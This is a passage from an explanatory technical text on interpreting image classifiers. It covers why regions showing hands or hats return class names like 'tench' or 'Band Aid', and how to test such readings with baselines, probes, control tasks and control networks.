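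Training can also make each patch's activations reflect mainly that patch's own content. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that patch maps often work badly in recent systems that combine images and text. They added a training term that raises the score for "cat" on patches inside a box around the cat and lowers it on patches outside, which made the maps much sharper. This method can't show what a classifier learned about hands without labels, because it requires someone to draw boxes around the hands and label them.

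## Interpreting the class names that a region returns

Suppose a classifier predicts "tench", "Band Aid" and "hammer" for a region that shows a hand. None of these names describes a hand, but many training photographs of the three classes probably include one. Anglers hold up tench, people wrap Band Aids around their fingers, and somebody is often gripping the hammer. The classifier could be responding to hands or to bare skin, and the names alone aren't enough to determine which.

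It is also better to report the class names separately for each photograph than to pool them. If the names are pooled from a hundred photographs of hands, "tench" may come from the photographs with fish and "hammer" from those with tools, without any contribution from the hands. But if a single photograph of a hand holding a fish returns "hammer", a hammer can't be responsible, because there isn't one in the photograph.

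A list can be turned into a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Look at about 50 random training photographs of each top class and note everything that recurs, including skin, clothing and backgrounds.
2. Cross out whatever recurs in only one of the classes.
3. Treat everything that remains as a rival hypothesis.
4. For each hypothesis, write down which other classes should also rank high, then check them. If the network responds to hands, "screwdriver" and "harmonica" should do well too.

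### Fingers, faces and arms behind class names

In several published findings, class names stand in for people or parts of people. The broadest finding comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which generated a picture for each group of similar activation vectors in GoogLeNet and arranged the pictures on a map, with similar groups close together. In a middle layer, one area of the map showed people. The classes this area supported were things people use ("hammer", "flute"), wear ("bow tie", "maillot") or do ("basketball").

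This finding is about people in general, since the team did not separate hands from faces or clothing, and it comes from a layer with some erratic labels. The generated pictures all showed similar skin colours, which the team suspected reflected the training photographs. A response found on light-skinned hands may therefore be weaker on darker ones, so the test photographs should include a range of skin tones.

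The evidence for hands is more specific for the tench. Brendel and Bethge searched all the validation photographs for the small patches that gave each class its highest scores in their BagNets. For "tench", these patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Photographs of tench usually show someone holding the fish up, so fingers are a good clue to the label. They also found that BagNets recognise a groom mainly by the transition from suit to neck, which also occurs in photographs of many other classes. A region showing a neck above a collar could therefore return "groom" in a photograph of any kind of event.

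In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues searched for a limited change to a photograph's pixels that made the classifier as confident as possible in a chosen class. When they chose "tench", human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports the same for a method that edits photographs with an image generator. Boreiko and colleagues had to use a network trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input, because an ordinary ResNet-50 became confident without anything recognisable appearing in the picture. Their result is therefore direct evidence only about the specially trained network, which classified 57.5 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly.

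These findings are easy to overinterpret, because a classifier can use an object as evidence for a class without needing it. Hohman and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier relied on hands holding fish to detect tench, which suggests that it should fail when nobody is holding the fish. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this on photographs from a web search. The classifier recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater. The underwater setting apparently made the fish harder to recognise, but even that difference is uncertain with only 40 photographs of each kind.

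A class name sometimes covers less than the word suggests. Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, left a VGG-16 unchanged and trained an added layer to mark the parts of a photograph that preserve its prediction. For "sunglass", the marked area covered the glasses and the face around them. When the face was hidden or outside the picture, the network wrongly predicted classes such as "shoe shop" and "loudspeaker". The team concluded that the network had learned to detect a face wearing sunglasses. They also found that it recognised soup bowls mainly when they contained food, and that its "rugby ball" class was closer to a rugby game. These are selected examples, without a count of how often the network failed. They also don't show that a face without glasses is enough to produce "sunglass",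 which matters when interpreting a face region.

The best-known example comes from *Inceptionism*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step towards what a network classified as a chosen object, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The team guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If arms help to raise the "dumbbell" score, a region that shows only an arm may well return "dumbbell".

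Testing a second network does not remove this kind of ambiguity. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected 322 misleading clues that one ImageNet classifier had learned and found that they also affected other leading classifiers. It attributes the clues mainly to the choice of training photographs. If two networks both return "tench" for hands, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but both learned from the same photographs of anglers, so their agreement doesn't show whether the fingers, the skin or the river bank is responsible.

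### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five explanations could account for the class names a classifier returns for an angler's hand. The classifier may be responding to hands, to skin colour or texture, or to information from the fish or the background. It may also have no particular response to the region, in which case the top names are just the nearest ones available. Whether we should expect the same names in new photographs depends on which explanation is correct.

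| Explanation | Empty hand, plain wall | Bare forearm, plain wall | Area beside a fish in a net, no hand | Grass, no hand or fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Yes | No | No | No |
| Skin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Object held | No | No | Yes, for the fish's name | No |
| Background | No | No | Yes, in a similar setting | Yes |
| Nearest available name | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

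A result is unstable if its scores barely exceed those of ordinary regions and the class names change when the box moves by a few pixels. A black-and-white copy of the photograph can help separate the effect of skin colour from that of shape, although removing the colour may lower other scores too.

The background alone can lead a classifier to name an object that isn't in the image. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the labelled object from ImageNet photographs, filled the gap with an inpainting network, and classified the 1,137 resulting scenes. Six representative networks named the missing object correctly in 13.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. A classifier might therefore label an empty river bank "tench" or another fish, so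 a fish's name at the hand is not enough to show that the hand, or even the fish, produced it.

A class name can also depend on two features together. Brendel and Bethge's patches showed both fingers and a green background, so either might be enough to produce "tench", or both might be necessary. Four kinds of region can test this: a hand on grass, a hand against a wall, grass alone and wall alone. If the hand raises the tench score by 3 both against the wall and on grass, its effect does not depend on the background. If it raises the score by 0.5 against the wall and by 5 on grass, the network responds mainly to the combination.

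### Hats that receive the name of another hat

The official list contains ten kinds of headwear, so the classifier will often give a hat that isn't on the list the name of one that is. If it labels a fedora "cowboy hat", the fedora may have activated a general hat feature, or its brim and crown may resemble a cowboy hat's.

Visual resemblance alone can strongly affect which class a network predicts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a detector for something round, shiny and metallic that helped the network to recognise scuba divers by their air tanks, but supported the class "steam locomotive" most. Another detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Across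 ten such additions, each tried on 1,000 photographs, about two in five photographs changed to the intended class. These results do not show that the network has a general category for sharks and baseballs.

Separating the two explanations for hats requires photographs of hats that look unlike the ten listed kinds and of objects that look like hats but aren't. If the network has a general hat feature, a beret, a turban and a top hat should each raise the scores of many headwear classes. If it responds only to resemblance, a knitted cap should return "bathing cap", and an upturned basket should score about as high for "sombrero" as a real straw hat does. The sunglasses are a reason to include bare heads and hats lying on tables too, because a network trained mostly on hats that people are wearing may respond to a covered head.

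### A ranking always has a top five

A ranking of 1,000 classes always has a top five, even when nothing in the region supports any of them. Those names can be unstable. In a webcam test by Yosinski and colleagues, camera noise alone changed the probabilities. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports a related weakness in modern classifiers, which can change their answer when a photograph shifts by a single pixel.

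Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer a partial explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output tends to approach a constant, which is roughly the best prediction possible without the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations in the later layers, so the output depended more on the network's built-in constants. The pattern held across eight datasets, including drawings and sketches of ImageNet objects, but not for images designed to cause errors. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks can behave differently if their outputs have no upper or lower limit and their layers do not rescale the activations.

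ImageNet's classes have similar numbers of training photographs, so the best answer that is the same for every image gives each class a probability of about 0.1 percent. When the classifier's output is close to this answer, the scores are almost equal, and camera noise or a small difference between two constants can decide which names come first. Hands are common in the training photographs, so an ordinary hand may not be unfamiliar in this sense, but a small hand enlarged to fill the whole input is more likely to be unfamiliar.

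Missing classes can explain only some of the odd patch labels that Joseph reported. The list has no class for children, so their top label was bound to be unsuitable, and Joseph suggested that the children's ethnicity might have contributed to the label "abaya". But the list does include "Granny Smith", a green apple, and the centre of the apple was still labelled "bagel". Perhaps the patch showed a round shape with a dip in the middle and too little of the rest of the apple.

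Joseph also notes that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The class list includes the goldfinch but not the colour or the wing, so even a correct class name may not show what the network was responding to.

### Subtracting each class's average score

Some classes may score fairly high for almost any region. To find out which names are specific to hands, one can subtract each class's average:

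baseline(c) = average region score for class c over many regions from many photographs

adjusted score(c) = region score(c) − baseline(c)

The baseline regions should be about the same size as the hands and scored by the same method. In this invented example, the subtraction moves "velvet" from first to last in the ranking for the hand.

| Class | Score for the hand | Baseline | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
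| Velvet | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Tench | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Band Aid | 5.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Hammer | 5.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

For a network that averages its last feature map, the adjusted score is w(c) · (h − average h), where h is the hand's activation vector. The constant b(c) cancels, so including it no longer makes a difference.

Random regions will include some hands, but this does little harm. Suppose a share p of them show hands, and let H be a class's average score for hands and O its average for everything else. The baseline is then p × H + (1 − p) × O, and subtracting it from H leaves

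(1 − p) × (H − O)

If one region in ten shows a hand, every class's average difference shrinks by 10 percent, so the order of the classes stays the same.

The choice of baseline determines what the subtraction removes. A baseline of random regions from all of ImageNet removes the names that score high everywhere. A baseline of regions from other photographs of anglers also removes much of what the setting contributes, so the adjusted score for "tench" should fall sharply if its high score came from the river bank. Some classes' scores also vary more between regions than others'. An adjusted score of 4 is unusual for a class that usually stays within 1 of its average, but not for one that often differs from its average by 5. Dividing each adjusted score by the class's standard deviation over the baseline regions corrects for this.

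### Grouping related classes

Evidence for one kind of object can be split among several class names. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where near-synonyms have separate sets of output weights, so a reader who looks at single words can miss what several predictions have in common. In an image classifier, a hat may moderately support "cowboy hat", "sombrero" and "bonnet" without any of them reaching the top five. Averaging the adjusted scores over all ten headwear classes can reveal this shared support. Taking the highest score in each group instead would favour large groups, because they have more chances to include a high score.

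Bersch and colleagues group classes by comparing their weights in the class head:

similarity(a, b) = w(a) · w(b) / (length of w(a) × length of w(b))

They calculated this for ten networks, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The resulting groups are sensible, with "hen" among other birds and "holster" among weapons. But this method would probably not put "tench", "Band Aid" and "hammer" together, because they have little in common apart from the hands in their photographs.

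The classes in a group such as "things people hold" have to be chosen by looking at the training photographs. Someone who hasn't seen the results can mark the classes in which hands often appear. If the group contains 200 of the 1,000 classes, five names drawn at random will include at least one member about 67 percent of the time, but three or more only about 6 percent of the time. One held object among the top five classes for a hand is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier associates hands with the things people hold.

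### Whether two names come from the same pixels

When a region showing fingers returns both "tench" and "Band Aid", both names may come from the fingers, or one may come from the fish at the region's edge. Mummani, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Peter Parker or Spiderman?*, test such pairs by blacking out segments of the image in order of their importance for one of the classes. Two names count as having separate sources if blacking out one set of segments cuts the first class's probability to a fifth or less of its original value while the second keeps at least four fifths, and blacking out a different set has the opposite effect. They count as having the same source if the test finds no such sets but finds a single set that cuts both probabilities to a fifth or less.

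In a photograph of a baseball player, a VGG-16 network gave "baseball" a probability of 0.513 and "ballplayer" 0.484. Blacking out 19 segments lowered "baseball" to 0.098 and raised "ballplayer" to 0.797. In a photograph of a dog, the top names were "Rhodesian ridgeback" at 0.628 and "Labrador retriever" at 0.160, which were alternative labels for the same dog. Blacking out nine segments lowered their probabilities to 0.001 and 0.014.

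Gkartzonika and colleagues also saw that their saliency maps for two easily confused classes covered the same area, while their maps for two objects in one photograph covered different areas.

The test has drawbacks when used on hands. Mummani and colleagues found that it often fails for names with very low probabilities, which are common when no class fits. The test also found a separate source for "moving van" in a photograph that contained no van, so a separate source doesn't mean that the name is right. The rise of "ballplayer" may partly reflect the fall of "baseball", so class scores are again a safer measure than probabilities. This test also needs a comparison mask.

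Two class names may depend on different properties of the same fingers. "Band Aid" might depend on their colour and "mitten" on their outline. If so, changing the colour of the fingers while keeping their shape should lower the score for "Band Aid" much more than the score for "mitten".

### When no sensible name appears

A network can encode hands even if the class names it predicts for hand regions make no sense. Similarly, anyone who looked only at the unstable top classes of Yosinski and colleagues' network would have missed its face channel.

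The class head ignores some changes in the activation vector if a network has more channels than classes, as a ResNet-50 does. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports altering one image until its class scores matched those of another. The match was almost exact for ResNets, yet the two images still looked different.

The argument does not apply to every network. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a ViT-B/16 has only 768 channels for 1,000 classes, so its class head can preserve all the information in the activation vector. The full list of 1,000 scores may therefore contain the information about hands even though the top five names do not. For example, a hand might slightly lower the scores of 300 animal classes without raising any score noticeably.

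A hand feature may also be present only in earlier layers, if later ones merge it into the evidence for "tench". *PatchLens* (2026) similarly warns that in language models, information that later layers rely on may never appear among the top-ranked words.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a reading can miss in systems that feed image patches into a language model. When they matched patch vectors with the model's output vocabulary, an AI judge found a suitable description among the top five matches for only 24 percent of patches. When they instead compared the same kind of vectors with those of words in about three million image captions, the figure rose to 68 percent. This large difference came from the method of reading the vectors. Both figures are averages across 15 systems and all the layers studied. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere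 in the picture, so the figures don't measure how well a patch describes its own location.

Since an image classifier has no captions to compare with, one can compare the activation vector of a region showing a hand with those of regions from other photographs to find the closest matches. If most of the matches show hands in different settings, the network probably encodes something about hands, whatever names the class head returns. A linear probe trained on labelled regions can test this more directly.

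## Testing the interpretation on annotated regions and control networks

Suppose "Band Aid", "mitten" and "hammer" keep appearing among a network's top classes for hands in the first few photographs. A researcher who picked these names because they fitted those photographs can't use the same photographs to test them. The test needs new photographs with the hands already marked, and a list of names that stays fixed:

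1. Score the hands in about 30 exploratory photographs and note which class names recur.
2. Write down the expected labels, the scoring method and the definition of a hit, for example at least one expected label in the top five.
3. Set the exploratory photographs aside.
4. Score hands in new photographs, and score matched controls in exactly the same way.
5. Compare how often the two groups produce a hit.

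The order matters because there are 1,000 class names to choose from. Suppose the researcher skips the second step, compares hands with controls for every class, and keeps each class that passes a threshold with a 5 percent false positive rate. About 50 classes will pass even if the network doesn't respond to hands at all, and some of them will probably be things that people hold.

A long list of expected labels also produces more hits among the controls, so it does not bias the comparison. But a hit should not count if the named object is in the photograph.

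### Photographs with marked hands or hats

In *Lending A Hand*, Bambach, Lee and colleagues created EgoHands by outlining hands in frames from head-mounted cameras. In *Contextual Attention for Hand Detection in the Wild*, Narasimhaswamy, Wei and colleagues (2019) created TV-Hand by drawing boxes around hands in frames from television series. They also created COCO-Hand by using a program to add boxes around hands in photographs from COCO, a general image collection. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, can be used for hats.

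| Collection | Images | Annotation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoHands | 4,800 frames from 48 videos | Outlines of 15,053 hands | Only four people, in three places |
| TV-Hand | 9,498 frames | Boxes around 8,646 hands | Half of the hands are very small |
| COCO-Hand | Part of COCO | Boxes derived by a program | Favours hands that are easy to detect |
| CelebA | More than 200,000 portraits | 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "wearing hat" | No boxes or outlines |

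The hand outlines in EgoHands stop at the wrist, so a bare forearm in the same frame can serve as a control with the same skin and lighting. Bambach and colleagues point out that methods based on skin colour would also pick up faces and other bare skin, and a test for hands has to rule out this confusion.

The 4,800 frames are worth far fewer than 4,800 independent photographs, because frames from one video show the same hands at the same table. A standard approximation for n frames, with m from each video and a correlation r between frames of the same video, is

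effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With 100 frames per video and a correlation of only 0.1 between frames within each video, the 4,800 frames are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. Having only four people is a further limit that statistical adjustment can't correct.

TV-Hand has more variety, with one or two frames from each of several thousand clips. About half its frames contain no hands and can supply background regions. The annotators also marked which side of each box joins the arm, which makes the adjoining forearm or sleeve easy to find. But about half the hands cover 1,000 pixels or fewer, roughly 33 by 33, in frames 360 pixels high. A crop enlarged to 224 pixels would show such a hand about 11 times as large as in the full frame, well beyond the enlargement used in standard training. Researchers who score crops should therefore keep only the larger hands.

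For COCO-Hand, a program detected 161,815 possible hands. The team discarded most of them because the predicted wrist was too far from a wrist that people had marked, so the remaining hands are probably clearer than average. For faces, one can use the boxes that Yang and colleagues drew on ImageNet, but only those in the validation photographs, because the network was trained on the others.

### Separating hands from skin

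This invented example uses one region per photograph so that the regions are independent. The researcher fixed the expected labels before scoring 200 regions of each kind.

| Region | Hits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Background | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Other bare skin | 104 of 200 | 52% |

The gap between hands and background is 35 percentage points. For two rates p and q, each from n regions, the approximate 95 percent interval is

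(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Here the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 0.046, so the interval runs from about 26 to 44 points. If the test had stopped there, it would have seemed to confirm that the network responds to hands.

The gap falls to 8 points (interval about −2 to 18) when the comparison is with other bare skin. Bare skin without a hand exceeds the background by 27 points (interval about 18 to 36). These results support the interpretation "skin" rather than "hand".

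They do not prove that hands have no effect of their own, since a gap of 8 or even 15 points would fit the interval. Detecting a true gap of 8 points with a probability of 80 percent would take about 600 regions of each kind. Pairing is cheaper. If each photograph supplies both a hand and a forearm, differences between photographs no longer blur the comparison. Suppose the 200 photographs include 36 in which only the hand produces a hit and 20 in which only the forearm does. The gap is still (36 − 20)/200 = 8 points, but the interval narrows to about 1 to 15:

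interval = gap ± 1.96 × √[36 + 20 − (36 − 20)²/200] / 200

However, the paired regions are close together. A crop of the forearm has to exclude the hand completely, and an activation vector at the forearm may contain information about the hand.

### ImageNet classifiers tested on hats and glasses

In *Flexible image analysis for law enforcement agencies with deep neural networks*, Bouma, Joosten and colleagues (2018) ran a related test on CelebA, using classifiers that were trained on ImageNet and took their input from a VGG network. They looked for seven attributes, such as hats, eyeglasses and earrings, that had a counterpart among ImageNet's concepts. Adding the more specific concepts below these in the hierarchy gave 94 concepts in all. The score for "hat" was the highest among the hat concepts.

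For comparison, the team trained new classifiers on CelebA's labels, using activations from VGG's second-to-last layer. In the table, accuracy is the average of the success rates on portraits with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Attribute | ImageNet classifiers: detected when present | ImageNet classifiers: correct when absent | ImageNet classifiers: accuracy | CelebA classifiers: accuracy |
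|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 80.8% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 45.8% | 96.9% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Earrings | 28.7% | 96.5% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Necklace | 29.0% | 99.7% | 64.3% | 71.5% |

The ImageNet classifiers did well on hats but missed most earrings and necklaces. Bouma and colleagues suggest that hats are easier because they are larger, and that ImageNet mostly shows such objects without anyone wearing them.

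The team trained a separate classifier for each concept in the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 concepts. Unlike the standard list of 1,000 classes, this collection includes "hat" as a concept with its own training photographs. The 84.6 percent therefore shows that a labelled concept can carry over from one kind of photograph to another, not that networks learn about hats without labels. The labels also apply to whole portraits, so the classifiers may have used something other than the hat.

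The missing test could be based on the same study. One could set the ten headwear classes on the standard list as the expected labels, outline the heads in a few hundred CelebA portraits, and compare heads in hats with bare heads.

### Linear probes

The classifiers trained on CelebA detected eyeglasses much better than the ready-made ones, though both received the same kind of activations. Class names can thus understate what the activations contain. For a region with activation vector h, a linear probe calculates

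probability of a hand = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training regions, but does not change the network.

A linear probe's accuracy on its training regions means little. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, which almost always lets the probe separate up to 2,049 regions perfectly, even if their labels are random. The test regions therefore have to come from other photographs, and for EgoHands preferably from other people.

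What the probe learns depends on its negative examples. A probe trained to tell hands from grass and sky can succeed by detecting skin. Both the training and test sets need forearms, necks and faces as negative examples, or the probe's accuracy will be misleading in the same way as the first comparison above.

#### Control tasks

Even on new photographs, a probe may succeed by learning a shortcut from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that read grammar from language networks. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possibilities. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They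 then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's slight advantage on the real task may have come from a greater ability to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on the real task at 97.2 percent.

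Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language network than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer. Someone who compares layers to find where an image classifier encodes hands could run into the same problem.

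Regions of photographs don't recur in identical form the way words do. If each region had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels for new photographs, and control accuracy would always be at chance. In ImageNet, the random labels can instead be assigned to the classes of the photographs, which recur across photographs.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a hidden state's position in a language model's chain of reasoning. Similar controls could be used for the class of a photograph. The first would give all regions from photographs of the same class one random label, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising the class. The second would shuffle the real labels among regions from the same class. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that tench photographs contain more hands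 than goldfinch photographs, but not which regions show them. If the real probe does no better than this one, it is detecting the setting rather than the object. In the language study, all 50 of the main probes did better than their shuffled controls.

Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control labels form an unnaturally simple task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control, so the best possible strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

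*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. One kind of probe reached 74.48 percent on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control task is independent of the network because its labels are random. If the activations identify each word clearly, they help a probe learn any labels attached to words, even random ones.

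For hands, selectivity is therefore more useful for ruling out probes than for ranking them. If a probe does equally well on both tasks, its accuracy is not evidence that the classifier encodes hands, but a difference of 30 points is not necessarily better evidence than one of 20.

### Comparing the best unit with the best of many filters

A search through thousands of units for the best hand detector will always return one, and some of that unit's success will be luck. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) provides a useful baseline for judging how much. They trained a network with a billion connections, without labels, to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested how well each unit separated 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other pictures, trying 20 thresholds per unit and keeping the best result.

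| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in a network with one layer | 71% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters sampled from the training images | 74% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

The best unit scored 16.9 points higher than always answering "no face". The best simple filter scored 9.2 points higher with no learning beyond the selection itself, so the unit's 7.7-point advantage over the filter is more relevant. The filters were not a perfect match for the units, since they were linear and the search covered a different number of candidates, but they still show how much can be gained by selecting among simple patterns.

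Anyone who searches for hand units, as Network Dissection does for many concepts, can add the same baseline by sampling random filters or random combinations of channels. Choosing the unit and its threshold on half of the photographs and reporting its accuracy on the other half also helps, because it removes the element of luck. But a simple filter that responds to skin colour would still do well, so the comparison with filters is still needed.

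### Networks with random weights

If an untrained network passes the same test as the trained one, training can't be the reason for the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency methods. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels.

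Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which is not trained. Integrated gradients and the product of input and gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A display that shows only the size of each contribution would have hidden this change, which is another reason to keep negative values when scoring a region.

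The same check works for class names. The researcher repeats the entire procedure on a network with random weights. This includes the exploratory step, because the random network will have its own recurring names. If the random network also produces a 35-point gap between hands and background, the gap probably reflects colour or texture that almost any set of filters would pick up.

Randomising only the class head tests which results depend on what the head has learned. Hands with similar activation vectors would still receive similar scores and share many of their top classes, but the names would be arbitrary, perhaps "toaster" and "giant panda". Recurring names are therefore evidence that the activation vectors are similar. The head's training is needed only to get names that make sense, such as the names of things people hold.

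#### Disputes about the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), one of several replies to Adebayo and colleagues, reports that sanity-check results depend on the task and the data. On specially designed tasks where the correct location was clear, guided backpropagation passed too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. A method that draws random noise would pass the check easily, since two unrelated noise patterns do not resemble each other. And if only the later layers are random, the earlier ones still determine much of the map. When Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of a VGG-16, hats, the contours of fingers and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant. A map that traces an angler's fingers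 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses fingers to recognise tench.

Randomising single layers of a ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, because connections that skip a layer carry activations past it. A control network for hands should therefore have random weights in every layer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient for a saliency method. Binder and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the checks are necessary when only some layers are random, since a faithful map should then change only to a limited extent. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation checks but was better than several gradient methods at finding areas whose removal lowered the output.

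*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses the test, randomising ten layers and measuring the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps. Pure noise would get nearly the highest possible value on this measure. The study also tests saliency maps more directly, by comparing them with the known locations of objects, and finds that larger networks do not consistently do better.

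#### Face units without any training

Random networks are a demanding control because they can respond selectively to objects. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined 100 versions of AlexNet with random weights. The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each position of a channel separately. On average, about 250 of them responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. At the significance level used, chance would account for at most about 43.

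The units also responded to new sets of faces, and responded less to faces with scrambled parts. Other units in the same random networks preferred other kinds of object. Finding a unit that prefers hands in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training produced the preference. That would require the trained network to have more such units than random networks do, or more selective ones.

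### Networks trained without visible faces

A random network lacks everything that training provides, so a network trained without one kind of object is a more specific control. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a detector and two human raters to remove every ImageNet photograph that showed a human or other primate face, even a drawn or cartoon one. They also dropped classes with too few photographs left, then trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 photographs in 736 classes.

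A gentler method is to blur the faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a program that describes in words what activates a unit. The study applied it to 12 networks trained on ImageNet with blurred faces and to ordinary networks of the same designs. Researchers then used unblurred photographs to inspect every unit whose description mentioned a face, a head or a facial feature.

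| Control network | Face selectivity in the control | In the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photographs with faces removed (Xu and colleagues) | 2 channels, average ratio 1.29 | 4 channels, average ratio 3.63 |
| 12 classifiers, faces blurred (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*) | 142 units | 213 units |
| Unsupervised network, frames with faces removed (Le and colleagues) | Best unit 72.5% accurate | Best unit 81.7% accurate |

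The ratio compares a channel's average response to faces with its response to the next most effective kind of object. A ratio of 1.29 means faces activated the channel only 29 percent more than that kind of object did. Five other AlexNets trained without faces each developed one or two such weakly selective channels, so the first result was not due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the activations of the deprived and ordinary networks, with faces as one of 205 categories. These classifiers recognised 86.5 percent of faces with the deprived AlexNet and 93.9 percent with the ordinary one. For ResNet-18, the figures were 92.9 and 96.0 percent. A probe can therefore detect an object well even if the underlying network was trained without it, because the probe can use features learned from other things. An accuracy of 90 percent from a probe for hands would be weak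 evidence that the network had learned anything from hands in particular.

The deprived network differed from the ordinary one in kind as well as degree. Its face channels responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, while the ordinary network's responded more strongly to upright ones. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the deprived network processed faces much as it did other objects. A similar test for hands might compare responses to ordinary hands and to hands with fingers in the wrong places.

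Le and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these, since their best unit performed worse than the best simple filter when the training frames contained no detected faces. But Le and colleagues measured one unit at a time, while Xu and colleagues' classifiers could combine a whole layer. The networks and training tasks also differed.

Each of these controls changes more than the faces. Xu and colleagues removed almost half of ImageNet's training photographs and 264 classes, so some of the lost selectivity may be due to less varied training. A better comparison would be a second network trained with the same number of photographs and classes removed, chosen without regard to faces. Blurring keeps the photographs but leaves the outline of the head and its position above the shoulders, which may be enough for the network to develop a unit that responds to clear faces. MILAN also makes mistakes,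 such as describing a unit for brass instruments and other things as "noodle dishes". Inspecting the labelled units by hand would remove false face units, but would not restore face units that MILAN had failed to label.

To apply this to hands, one would run a hand detector over ImageNet's training photographs, check its results, and train two networks, one without the photographs that show hands and the other without an equal number of similar photographs. If both networks predict "Band Aid" and "mitten" for hands equally often, those predictions don't depend on having hands in the training data. Blurring the hands instead would preserve more of the data but would also blur many of the objects that people hold.

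### Planting an answer in the network

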